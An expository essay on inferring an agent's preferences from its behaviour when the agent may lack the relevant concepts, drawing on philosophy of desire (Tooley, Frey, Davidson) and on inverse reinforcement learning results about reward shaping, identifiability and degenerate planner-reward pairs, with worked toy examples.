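# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour when it may lack the relevant concepts

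## What it means to prefer something one has no concept of

Preference inference means estimating what an agent wants from its choices or actions. Economists infer preferences from purchases, biologists from watching animals work for food or shelter, and computer scientists from recordings of people or trained programs. The *observer*, the person or program that does the inferring, normally states the result in its own vocabulary, which the agent may not share.

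Suppose that programmers train a neural network to play a simple platform game. Each level has one coin, which the network earns points for touching, and in training the coin is always at the right-hand end. After enough practice, the network runs right and touches the coin almost every time. Most people watching would say that it wants the coin. Now suppose that nothing inside the network registers coins, so deleting the coin from the screen leaves the network's internal state unchanged. The claim that it wants coins might then be false, or it might be a loose way of saying that the network runs right. It might also be true in some sense that does not depend on what the network can represent, but then an observer should be able to say what that sense is. Philosophers have debated the same puzzle for decades, mostly using dogs and newborn babies as examples.

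### Basic terms

An agent *prefers* A to B if it ranks A above B, so that it would take A when it could have either. Choices can also indicate how strong a preference is. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water. If they would take a guaranteed coffee over an even gamble between tea and water, they value coffee more than halfway between water and tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that, from a large enough set of pairwise preferences in a minimally rational person, one can derive how much the person prefers each thing to the others. Most of the philosophers discussed below write about desire rather than preference, but their arguments carry over, since a creature that cannot want X at all can hardly want it more than Y.

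A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, usually written π(a|s). It describes an agent's behaviour completely, but not the purpose of that behaviour. In the platform game, part of a policy might be to run right with probability 0.95 and jump with probability 0.05 on flat ground, and always to jump at the edge of a pit.

A *reward function* is a numerical score R(s, a) for states or actions. The observer models the agent as maximising the expected total over time, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If touching the coin scores 10, everything else scores 0 and γ is 0.9, then a coin reached at step 2 adds 8.1 to the total and a coin reached at step 20 adds about 1.2, so the best policy reaches the coin quickly. Programmers write a reward function to train a network, and an observer may later attribute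 a reward function to the network. The two are easy to confuse because they share a name, but they need not match.

In economics, *revealed preference* is the method of using someone's choices among options to infer how they rank them. If a customer buys an apple when she could have bought a pear for the same price, the economist records that she prefers the apple. The method does not take into account what she thinks a pear is, or whether she saw the pears.

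*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's actions. Suppose a courier rides the long way round every morning. An IRL program might take a map and a list of features for each street, such as length, gradient and number of traffic lights, and search for weights on those features that make the long route the best one. It might return a heavy penalty on hills, though more than one set of weights will usually fit. The observer also chooses the features, so if the courier is avoiding a dog and the list doesn't include dogs, the program can only fit the detour using the features it has.

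Philosophers dispute what a concept is, but here the word has a thin meaning: a distinction that the agent's internal state can register and on which its choices can depend, with or without language. An agent's concepts sort the states of the world into classes, called the *agent's partition*, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same class. If two states s and s′ fall into the same class, the policy must treat them alike, so that π(·|s) = π(·|s′). The converse fails, and this causes much of the observer's difficulty. An agent may act alike in two states that it can tell apart, because the difference does not matter to it.

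### Situations that look alike in behaviour

Three guests at a buffet leave the samphire, an edible seashore plant, untouched. The first has never heard of it and thinks it is decoration around the fish. The second knows samphire and would like some, but can't see the dish behind a bread basket. The third sees it but finds samphire too salty. A camera over the table records the same behaviour from all three guests. An economist who concludes from the recording that they all prefer the other dishes to samphire is right only about the third.

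The same three explanations are possible when the network runs past a coin. It may be unable to represent coins, so that levels with and without one fall into the same class of its partition. It may be able to represent coins but have failed to register this one, which lies off the edge of the screen. Or it may register the coin without any of its actions depending on that. With the guests, interventions reveal the differences. Moving the bread basket changes only what the second guest does. Telling the first guest what the green stuff is may change what she does, but that depends on a fact about her that is not in the original record. The salt-averse guest would act differently only if the samphire itself were different. The network's case is awkward because a great many such interventions may fail to distinguish a network that cannot represent coins from one that represents them but is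 indifferent to them, since moving a coin does not change the behaviour of either.

An observer may also lack a concept that the agent has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes an experiment by Giurfa and colleagues (2001) with honeybees. The researchers trained some bees to fly down whichever corridor matched the colour of the room they had entered through, and trained others to take the corridor that differed. When the researchers replaced colours with smells, the bees applied the same rule immediately. Suppose the colour of the entrance varied but an observer logged only the colour of the chosen corridor. The observer would see a bee choose blue about as often as yellow, and would conclude that it was indifferent or that its choices were noise. The bee has a firm preference about whether the colours match, but the log does not record this relation, so more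 data of the same kind would not help. The observer therefore attributes too little to the agent, whereas an observer is tempted to attribute too much when the agent is the one that lacks a concept.

### Three readings of "it prefers X"

Philosophers have long distinguished two kinds of report about what someone thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Benjamin Franklin, who invented bifocals and was also the first US postmaster general. Sam may believe that Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general did, if he doesn't know they were the same man. A *de dicto* report is meant to capture how Sam thinks of the matter, so replacing "Franklin" with "the first postmaster general" can make it false. A *de re* report only picks out the thing his belief is about, so the observer may use any name or description that fits.

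A preference can be understood in three ways. The content of a preference *under the agent's own description* (de dicto) comes from the agent's concepts. A preference *for the thing described* (de re) is one an observer attributes in their own words, whether or not the agent has the concepts behind them. An *informed preference* is the one the agent would have if it acquired the missing concept.

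Scurvy provides a case where the three differ. According to the magazine Distillations, the British navy issued the crew of George Anson's six warships several popular treatments in the eighteenth century, including vinegar and "elixir of vitriol", a mixture of sulphuric acid and alcohol. Nobody aboard had the concept of ascorbic acid, or vitamin C. Sea History (2020) recounts that Holst and Frölich produced a scurvy-like condition in guinea pigs in 1907 and restored the animals' health with raw cabbage. Albert Szent-Györgyi identified the substance responsible twenty years later. Suppose the ship's surgeon offers a sick sailor either lemon juice or the elixir, and the sailor takes the elixir because the navy trusts it. Does he prefer having ascorbic acid to going without?

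In his own terms, he has no preference about ascorbic acid, because he has no concept of it. If we go by what the two doses contained, he prefers to go without it, since he chose the dose that had none. But his informed preference is the opposite, because he would drink the lemon juice if he knew what ascorbic acid is and what it does to scurvy.

The de re answer depends on which of the agent's attitudes the observer starts from. The sailor also wants whatever will cure him, and what will cure him is ascorbic acid. An observer who starts from that want, rather than from his choice of cup, can report just as correctly that ascorbic acid is what he wants. Both reports are de re, and each is accurate about the attitude it starts from, so a de re attribution is incomplete until the observer says which attitude it redescribes. This requirement is hard to meet for the coin network, because it is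 unclear whether the network has any attitude to start from.

### Tooley's and Frey's arguments

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), the philosopher Michael Tooley argued that nobody can want what they have no concept of. He used this to conclude that newborn babies have no right to life, but we can assess the claim about desire separately.

For Tooley, to say that A has a right to X is roughly to say that if A desires X, others have an obligation, other things being equal, not to deprive A of it. On a purely behavioural reading of "desire", a machine that searches for an electrical outlet when its batteries run low desires to recharge, yet Tooley takes it as a conceptual truth that a machine without consciousness has no rights. He therefore adds two conditions, that A must be a subject of experiences and that A must be capable of desiring X. He also argues that the right to life belongs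 to this subject and not to its body, since if some future technology overwrote an adult's memories, beliefs and character, we would say that someone had been destroyed, though no organism had died.

Tooley argues that a desire, fully spelled out, is a desire that a certain proposition be true. "John wants an apple" is short for something like "John wants it to be the case that he eats an apple in the next few minutes". One cannot desire that a proposition be true without understanding it, or understand it without having the concepts it contains, so "the desires a thing can have are limited by the concepts it possesses". To want to go on existing as a subject of experiences, a creature must have the concept of such a subject and believe that it is one. Tooley thinks everyday observation makes it clear that newborn babies, like newborn kittens, have no concept of a continuing self. If he is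 right, neither can desire their own continued existence.

A man in a passing depression says that he wishes he were dead, a sleeper wants nothing at the moment, and a slave may have been conditioned to want slavery, yet we still think that others can violate these people's rights. Tooley handles these counterexamples by widening his account to cover what someone would now desire were it not for emotional disturbance, temporary unconsciousness or conditioning. This takes him part of the way towards an informed preference, but only for people who already have the concepts that the missing desire would involve. Wanting a pain to stop requires only a concept of that sensation and no concept of a self, so Tooley is willing to say that a kitten desires not to suffer and has a right not to be tortured.

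The argument applies to preferences as the agent itself conceives of them. If the content of a desire is a proposition that the agent must understand, the conclusion follows almost at once, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject that account of content. The argument does not show that an observer is wrong to say an infant wants something the infant could not describe, and it does not show what the infant would want if it could think about its future. Nor does it exclude creatures that lack language, because Tooley denies that concepts depend on words. He thinks that finding out whether an animal has the concept of a continuing self may take "fairly subtle experimental techniques", and admits that the answer for adult animals could be deeply disturbing.

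In *Interests and Rights* (1980), R. G. Frey argues that some desires require language because they rest on beliefs. A book collector wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one, and on Frey's account this means believing that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A creature without language has no sentences to hold true, so it lacks beliefs of this kind and the desires that rest on them. If interests depend on desires, it has no interests either. In the passage reprinted as *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), Frey insists that animals are conscious and can suffer, but denies that they have the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences and acts as their own.

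So a kitten in pain wants the pain to stop on Tooley's view, but wants nothing on Frey's. Tooley still lets an observer redescribe the wants an animal does have. If Frey is right, even a de re report fails, because the animal has no wants to report. But his claim that beliefs are always about sentences is hard to accept. A child who is learning the word "ball" must already believe that there is a ball in front of her, or she would have nothing to attach the word to.

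Donald Davidson raised a more careful version of the worry about language. Suppose a dog barks up a tree into which a cat has fled. The dog might believe that the cat is in the tree, that the small furry object is in the tree, or that the cat is in the tallest thing in the yard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson argued that without speech, no evidence could settle which description matches the dog's way of thinking. This weakens our confidence in de dicto reports but doesn't prove that dogs have no thoughts. Critics such as Armstrong, Allen and Bekoff, and Bermúdez reply that studying what an animal can and cannot discriminate would narrow the options, provided that observers stipulate meanings for their words that are no richer than the animal's abilities. In the terms used here, they propose to measure the agent's partition and then use it to describe the agent's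 preference.

### Replies

One reply is that desiring something does not require understanding a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory the most widely held account of desire. In its simplest form, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about. A hungry newborn cries, roots and sucks, which tends to keep it alive, so by that standard it desires to stay alive, whether or not it has the concept of being alive. But the simple theory counts too many things as desires. It implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter, that Tooley's machine desires to recharge, and that the network desires the coin and the right-hand wall equally, since its dispositions bring about contact with both.

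Philosophers have refined the theory in several ways, and the choice among them matters here. The more popular version defines a desire for p as a disposition to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring about p. That excludes the stutter, but it brings back beliefs about p, and with them the question of concepts. Millikan and Papineau instead identify a desire with a state whose *function* is to produce a certain result. Training strengthened the network's habit of running right because it led to points, and the points came from the coin and not from the wall. So, by analogy, there is a case for saying that the habit is *for* getting coins, even though nothing in the network registers one. This is probably the best sense one can give to "it wants coins" in the opening example. It is a de re sense, and it depends on the network's history, which an observer who only watches it play does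 not have. Schroeder's learning-based theory counts against saying that the network wants coins. On that theory an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning, and in the game the scoring program, outside the network, detects the coin.

Some philosophers would object that all these theories leave out caring. *Desires and beliefs* (1996), a chapter of David DeGrazia's *Taking Animals Seriously*, argues that to desire a thing is to be disposed to "go for" it and also to care about getting it. A wind-up toy that moves towards an object does not desire it, because the toy is not conscious and cares about nothing. This condition excludes the toy without mentioning concepts, so caring about a thing is a separate requirement from having a concept of it. A newborn may well care about being fed without having a concept of feeding. Similarly, whether a network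 cares about anything is a separate question from whether it can tell a coin from a bush.

Armstrong agrees with Davidson that we cannot say how a dog thinks, but he denies that attributing a belief to it is an attempt to do so. When we say that the dog believes the cat is up the tree, we mean, roughly, that it has some concept that picks out the animals we call cats, another that picks out the things we call trees, and a third for the relation between them. Wants can be treated the same way. An owl has no word for voles, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be a fact about what would satisfy it, namely eating the vole soon, rather than merely possessing it or eating it some day. Davidson answered that even concepts like the dog's require many background beliefs about cats and trees, which no one could have grounds to attribute to a creature without speech.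 His critics find this requirement so strong that two people could hardly share a topic if it held.

Armstrong's reply justifies an observer in describing an agent's preferences with words the agent lacks. The agent must still have some concept that picks out the same thing in its own way, and in Tooley's example such a concept is hard to find. An infant wants milk and warmth, and it must go on existing to get them. *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, a chapter on the moral standing of animals, observes that not dying first is a necessary condition for satisfying almost any desire. But wanting something does not entail wanting everything it depends on. A man looking forward to tomorrow's match may never have thought about the stadium's foundations, even though the match depends on their holding overnight.

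David Boonin takes up the informed reading. The blog post *Boonin's Defense of Sentience Criterion* (2009) explains that he separates people's actual desires from their ideal desires, which are those they would have if they were calm, rational and accurately informed. On this account, an infant has no actual desire to live but would desire to live if it were rational and fully informed. Secular Pro-Life, a campaign group that rejects Boonin's view of abortion, states the counterfactual more openly: the newborn would want to keep its future if it were fully informed, and so more cognitively sophisticated than it is. That is a much larger change than the sailor needed. He already had a settled wish to be well and only had to learn one fact about chemistry to know which cup served it. The infant would have to acquire the concept of a future and most of the mind needed to want one, so it is fair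 to ask whether the resulting preference is still the infant's. According to a review of his book *A Defense of Abortion*, however, Boonin thinks we cannot attribute a desire in any sense to a being that has no actual desires at all.

Tooley's argument against a principle about potential bears on this. He imagines a chemical that would turn a kitten into a cat with the mental powers of an adult human. Such a cat would have a right to life, but he finds it implausible that the kitten has one, before the injection or just after it, merely because of what it would become. If he is right, an informed preference that depends on building a new mind carries little weight for the creature as it is. This doesn't affect the sailor's informed preference, because he lacks only a fact.

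The last group of replies accepts Tooley's premise about desire but disputes another step in his argument for the moral conclusion. Suppose an uncle you have never heard of leaves you millions, and a lawyer defrauds you of the money before you learn of it. *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing* argues that the lawyer has harmed you, even though you never wanted or missed the inheritance, because you would have enjoyed what the money bought. Death harms an animal in the same way, by depriving it of satisfactions it would have had, even if it has no thoughts about its future. Gary Varner, in *In Nature's Interests?*, goes further and argues that every living organism has interests that we ought to protect, other things being equal. On this view, an oak has an interest in water whether or not it has desires.

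These accounts don't establish a preference under any of the three readings, because they describe what is good for the agent, not how it ranks things. An observer who infers from a creature's biology that water is good for it has not inferred that it prefers water, though it is easy to confuse "it needs X" with "it wants X". What is good for a creature can differ from what it wants. *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing* considers a moral rule that counts only a creature's present desires, and assumes for the sake of argument that animals have no desires about their own future. Under that rule, a hungry dog has a claim to food, but once it has eaten and fallen asleep, killing it would frustrate none of its desires.

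## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many reward functions

An agent's needs do not determine its preferences, so an observer has to infer those preferences from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this inference precise enough to show where it fails. The observer knows the possible states and actions, the discount factor γ, the probability T(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the agent's policy π. The observer then looks for a reward function R under which an agent of some assumed kind would follow π.

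Assuming that the observer knows π exactly is reasonable if the observer can watch the agent for long enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if the agent keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to a state on which it takes each action converges on the true probability. The ambiguities below are therefore not caused by a shortage of data.

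Suppose a gatherer moves between a camp and a berry bush. At each step it either stays where it is or walks to the other place. Its reward R is 2 for staying at the bush, −1 for walking in either direction and 0 for staying at the camp, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Staying at the bush forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. From the camp, walking to the bush immediately is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and waiting one step first is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Leaving the bush is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is less than the 4 from staying. The best policy is therefore to walk to the bush and stay there.

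An observer who sees the policy but not R must try to recover R from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem in 2000 and acknowledged then that several rewards can fit the same behaviour. The crudest example is a constant reward. If the gatherer earned 7 for every action in every place, all policies would score the same, so walking to the bush and staying there would be as good as any. Cao and colleagues call this case pathological. An observer could rule it out by requiring the observed actions to be strictly better than the alternatives, but a great many rewards would still fit.

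### Potential shaping

Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state the agent moves to. Along any path, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Everything the agent could do from a given starting state loses the same amount, so the ranking of its actions stays the same.

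For the gatherer, let the potential be 0 at the camp and 4 at the bush. Walking to the bush now gives a reward of −1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 1, and staying there gives 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 0. Walking back to the camp gives −1 + 0 − 4 = −5, and staying at the camp still gives 0. At the camp, setting out is still worth 1 and waiting 0.5. At the bush, staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth −4.5, so the gap is still 4.5. The policy is the same, but the explanation for it is different. Under R, the gatherer puts up with a walk it dislikes because it likes being at the bush. Under R′, it enjoys the walk out, gets nothing from being at the bush, and stays because leaving would be very unpleasant.

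So far the gatherer has always taken the best action. Real agents' choices vary, and most current work on IRL assumes a *softly optimal* agent, meaning that the worse an action is, the less often the agent takes it. The agent maximises its total reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices spread out. Its policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in state s and then continuing softly, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Economists use an equivalent model called *dynamic discrete choice*, in which the variation comes from random influences on the agent's payoffs that the researcher cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable units the two models predict exactly the same behaviour.

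With λ = 1, a softly optimal gatherer with reward R sets out from the camp 55% of the time and stays at the bush 98.5% of the time. These percentages are more informative than a record of the best action alone, because they also show how much better one action is than another. But they can't distinguish R from R′, because shaping doesn't change any of these differences.

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, for the economists' version of the problem, that rewards producing the same behaviour differ only by shaping. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for IRL. If the agent is softly optimal, the observer knows the environment and λ, and rewards depend only on the state and the action, then two rewards produce the same policy if and only if one is a shaped version of the other. Where the outcome of an action is uncertain, the shaping term uses the expected potential of the next state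 in place of Φ(s′). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind from finite to continuous state spaces.

The proof by Cao and colleagues is constructive. Choose any function v of the state, and set

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

They show that this reward produces the observed policy and that v is then the agent's value function. The behaviour does not restrict v. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The gatherer's reward consists of four numbers, one for each action in each place. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, because the probabilities in each place must add up to 1. The two missing numbers are the values of being at the camp and at the bush.

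Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward log π, which credits each action with the logarithm of its own probability. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, make practical use of this reward, but it is nearly empty as a description of what anyone wants. Under it, the future is worth nothing to the gatherer, and the reward for an action depends only on how likely the gatherer already was to take it. They also note that behaviour does not fix the scale of the reward separately from λ. Doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer cannot tell an agent with strong preferences and erratic choices from one with weak preferences and steady choices.

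### What a second environment adds

A flood now turns the gatherer back whenever it sets out from the camp. Both actions at the camp therefore leave it there and differ only in their immediate rewards, so the three reward functions predict different behaviour.

| | R | R′ | log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the camp | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Setting out from the camp | −1 | 1 | −0.59 |
| Staying at the bush | 2 | 0 | −0.01 |
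| Setting out from the bush | −1 | −5 | −4.23 |
| Share of steps at the camp on which it sets out, path open | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| The same share, path flooded | 27% | 73% | 55% |

The predictions differ because the flood separates the immediate reward for setting out from the rewards that follow. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the observer sees softly optimal behaviour for the same reward in two environments that differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, the reward is determined up to an added constant. The open path and the flooded one differ enough, so watching the gatherer in both would leave only that constant unknown. Amin and Singh had shown something similar for agents that always take the best action, but their result requires several well-chosen environments and a reward that depends only on the state, and it leaves the reward's scale unknown as well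 as the constant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a mechanical test of whether two environments suffice when the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of listed features, such as the courier's hills and traffic lights. A program stacks the equations from both environments into one matrix and checks whether its rank equals the number of unknowns, which is two values for each state plus one weight for each feature. With "walking" and "resting at the bush" as the only features, the open and flooded paths pass the test. Not even the constant is left undetermined, because no mixture of those two features gives the same reward for everything. But the test takes the list of features as given, so it can't detect that a feature is missing, such as the dog that the courier was avoiding.

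These results also depend on how the observer writes the reward. In the table, R′ gives 1 for setting out. If a reward may also depend on where the agent arrives, the observer can treat that 1 as a bonus for reaching the bush. A gatherer turned back by the flood then misses the bonus and loses the usual 1 for its effort, so R′ predicts that it will set out 27% of the time, just as R does. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such shaping preserves the best policies whatever the transitions are, provided that γ stays the same. To tell R′ from R, the observer needs an agent with the same reward and a different discount factor. A gatherer that cared only about the present step would set out 27% of the time under R and 73% under R′, even on the open path.

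When no second environment is available, economists usually fill in the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. In Kang's example, a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the researcher supplies the cost of a new engine and estimates the rest. Another common choice is to assign zero reward to doing nothing. This is harmless for describing behaviour in the original environment, since every policy fits some reward with that property, but it can lead to wrong predictions elsewhere. If the gatherer's true reward is R and an economist assumes that staying put is worth zero in both places, the only reward that fits is R′, and the economist will predict that the gatherer keeps wading out into the flood.

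### Comparing sources of evidence

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to rank sources of evidence by how much they leave open about the reward. It treats each source as a function f from the true reward to data. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable from that data if f(R₁) = f(R₂), so f sorts all possible rewards into groups. A source f is *no more ambiguous* than a source g if every pair of rewards that is indistinguishable under f is also indistinguishable under g. If an observer could compute g's data from f's, then g would leave at least as much open as f, so processing data cannot reduce its ambiguity.

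A record of only the gatherer's best actions fits many reward functions. Any walking cost below 2, whether 0.1 or 1.9, makes it worth going to the bush and staying there. The action frequencies of a softly optimal gatherer narrow the possibilities to reward functions that differ only by shaping. These frequencies reveal more about the walking cost than the best actions do, because changing the cost changes the gap in value between staying and setting out.

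Comparisons between whole courses of life can distinguish reward functions that no record of choices can. For example, an observer might ask the gatherer whether it would rather spend for ever at the camp or for ever at the bush. Under R, the total is 0 for the camp and 4 for the bush. Under R′, both totals are 0, because the potential of the starting place is subtracted from each. The gatherer never faces this choice in ordinary life, since it always starts from where it is. Its answer would show whether the bush itself matters to it, provided that it had the concepts to understand the question.

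How much ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for, and Skalse and colleagues use the same ordering to judge this. A use *tolerates* the ambiguity of a source if every reward consistent with the source gives the same result. Ranking policies in a fixed environment tolerates shaping, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves. For example, from the camp, walking to the bush and staying there beats never leaving by exactly 1 under R, R′ and log π. Predicting behaviour after a flood does not tolerate shaping, and neither does saying what the gatherer likes, which is the use that matters here. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The wrong reward is acceptable to someone who only wants a machine to copy an expert, provided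 the copying goes well, but not to someone who wants to know the expert's motives.

### When the agent may not be rational

All the results so far rest on an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into actions, which the data cannot confirm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen is softly optimal for some reward. If the gatherer spent most of its time walking in circles, a program would find a reward for walking in circles. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the agent reasons in the assumed way.

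People don't reason that way. Skalse and Abate note, for example, that most IRL methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, while psychologists have found that people overweight the immediate present and often care about risk for its own sake. They also cite Chan and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a wrong model of the decision maker can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that mistakes about which options the agent was choosing from can be catastrophic. Such mistakes are easy to make when the agent doesn't know that some of its options exist.

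An observer cannot learn both an agent's reward and its way of deciding from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. It defines a *planner* as a function p that takes in a reward and gives out a policy, so all of the agent's good sense, bias and confusion belongs to its planner. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Every reward R is part of such a pair, because one possible planner gives out π whatever reward it receives. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

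They identify three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. Each gives a strange theory of the simple gatherer, which always walks to the bush and stays. In the first, the gatherer has no preferences and acts on reflex, so its reward is 0 everywhere and its planner ignores rewards. In the second, it greedily seeks the highest immediate reward and gets 1 for whatever it does, at the moment it does it. In the third, it seeks the lowest immediate reward and gets −1 for whatever it does. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the pair that seems right also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The gatherer then hates being at the bush but skilfully pursues the opposite of what it wants, so the two reversals cancel out.

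A second environment settled the shaping problem, but it does not settle this one. If the gatherer keeps wading into the flood, an observer who favours R can say that it plans badly in floods. An observer who favours the mirror image can also explain any behaviour the sensible theory explains, because the two theories predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory that fits, as a scientist naturally would, makes matters worse. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns the simplest pair that fits the policy into the policy itself, so the policy is hardly more complex than that pair. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The reflex theory, for instance, is just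 the policy plus the words "and the reward is zero". The degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair. The mirror image adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't determine whether the gatherer likes or hates the bush.

This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible theory of the gatherer has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as negation and finding the largest of several numbers, which seems fair. Their claim that the theory a person would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones has weaker support, and they offer it as a conjecture. A theory that separates someone's preferences from their errors has to include how strong each of their biases is. In one experiment, thinking about the last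 digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures, or the same person on different days, would also disagree about which behaviour reflects preference and which is error. All this makes the conjecture plausible, but the mirror image is a serious problem even without it.

Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, if no reward is ruled out, anyone acting on the agent's behalf risks at least half of the greatest possible loss, whatever they do. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly work out what others want and broadly agree about it. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they specify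 which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

The blog post *Humans interpreting humans* proposes one such assumption. Most people would agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that person would usually agree. The post explains this by saying that people judge one another with much the same mental machinery, which they also apply to themselves. It therefore suggests treating one person's view of another's preferences and rationality as evidence about them. This evidence favours the sensible theory over its mirror image, since nobody thinks that people who eat when hungry want to starve and consistently fail to.

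A reader called Veedrac objected that the tie between reward functions was never real. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a related post, replies that having a preference is an interpretation an observer places on an agent, not a fact about the world. Veedrac answered with a comparison to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and neither choice is more correct, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, a person really does like happiness more than agony, whatever numbers a theorist uses. The post's author denied that a generic outside observer would have to describe people as having any particular preferences, and said it was enough that people have them from their own point of view.

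The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what behaviour shows. The theorem covers only what an observer can learn from the policy, while Veedrac relies on how happiness and agony feel, which is evidence from outside the policy. If an observer may also use feelings, reports or the workings of the brain, these could help them choose between reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. This is harder for agents unlike us. People understand each other using mental machinery they share, but there is no special reason to trust it when the agent is a frog or a neural network. Its judgements about the direction of an agent's preferences also come with human concepts, so an observer who relies on it may unknowingly choose a reward function stated in concepts the agent lacks.

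Researchers can also restrict the planner in narrower ways. Some have tried to learn the planner in a separate step before estimating the reward, which Skalse and Abate report is difficult in practice. Others infer the reward together with the agent's *construal*, the simplified model of the task that the agent uses to plan.

### When the agent cannot tell the states apart

Missing concepts add a separate ambiguity, which can arise even when the agent is perfectly rational. The agent sees only φ(s), the class of its partition that contains state s, so it has to act on averages. In a single choice with no later consequences, it values an action a at E[R(s, a) | φ(s)], the average reward for a over the states the agent might be in.

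Now add to the reward for some action a term w(s) that averages to zero within every class, so that E[w | φ(s)] = 0. The average reward for the action becomes

E[R(s, a) + w(s) | φ(s)] = E[R(s, a) | φ(s)] + 0,

which is what it was before. Every action is worth as much to the agent as it was, so no choice changes, whether the agent always takes the best action or is only softly optimal. (A term added equally to all the actions would cancel out anyway, so the zero average matters when w applies to one action and not to another.)

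Suppose the gatherer is already at the bush, so there is no walk, and it sees only colour. Of the red berries, 90% are ripe and 10% are wax decoys, and picking one subtracts 0.5 from the reward. If a ripe berry is worth 1 and a wax one 0, a red berry is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average, so picking it gains 0.4. If anything red is worth 0.9, picking also gains 0.4. The second reward function values each ripe berry 0.1 less and each wax one 0.9 more, but these differences average out across red berries, since 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the gatherer behaves identically under both.

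The same behaviour fits any other rewards x for a ripe berry and y for a wax one that satisfy 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9. The gatherer prefers wax berries to ripe ones if x = 0.8 and y = 1.8, and dislikes wax berries if x = 1.1 and y = −0.9, but it picks in the same way in both cases because it never knows which kind is in front of it.

This ambiguity grows as the observer's distinctions become finer relative to the agent's. For each action, the reward has one number for every state the observer recognises, and each class in the agent's partition gives one equation those numbers must satisfy. If the observer sorts red things into ten kinds and the gatherer treats them all as red, nine of the ten numbers for each action can be chosen freely. An observer who describes the world in more detail therefore needs more evidence to choose among the rewards that fit.

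An observer who overlooks the gatherer's blindness may rule out the true reward. Suppose the observer can see which berries are wax, treats "ripe" and "wax" as two states, and assumes that the gatherer can tell them apart too. The gatherer picks wax as readily as fruit, so a standard IRL program infers that the reward for wax must exceed the 0.5 deducted for picking it, which rules out the first reward. The theorem about shaping still holds, but it covers only agents that know which state they are in. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the program has put into the reward something that belongs in the planner.

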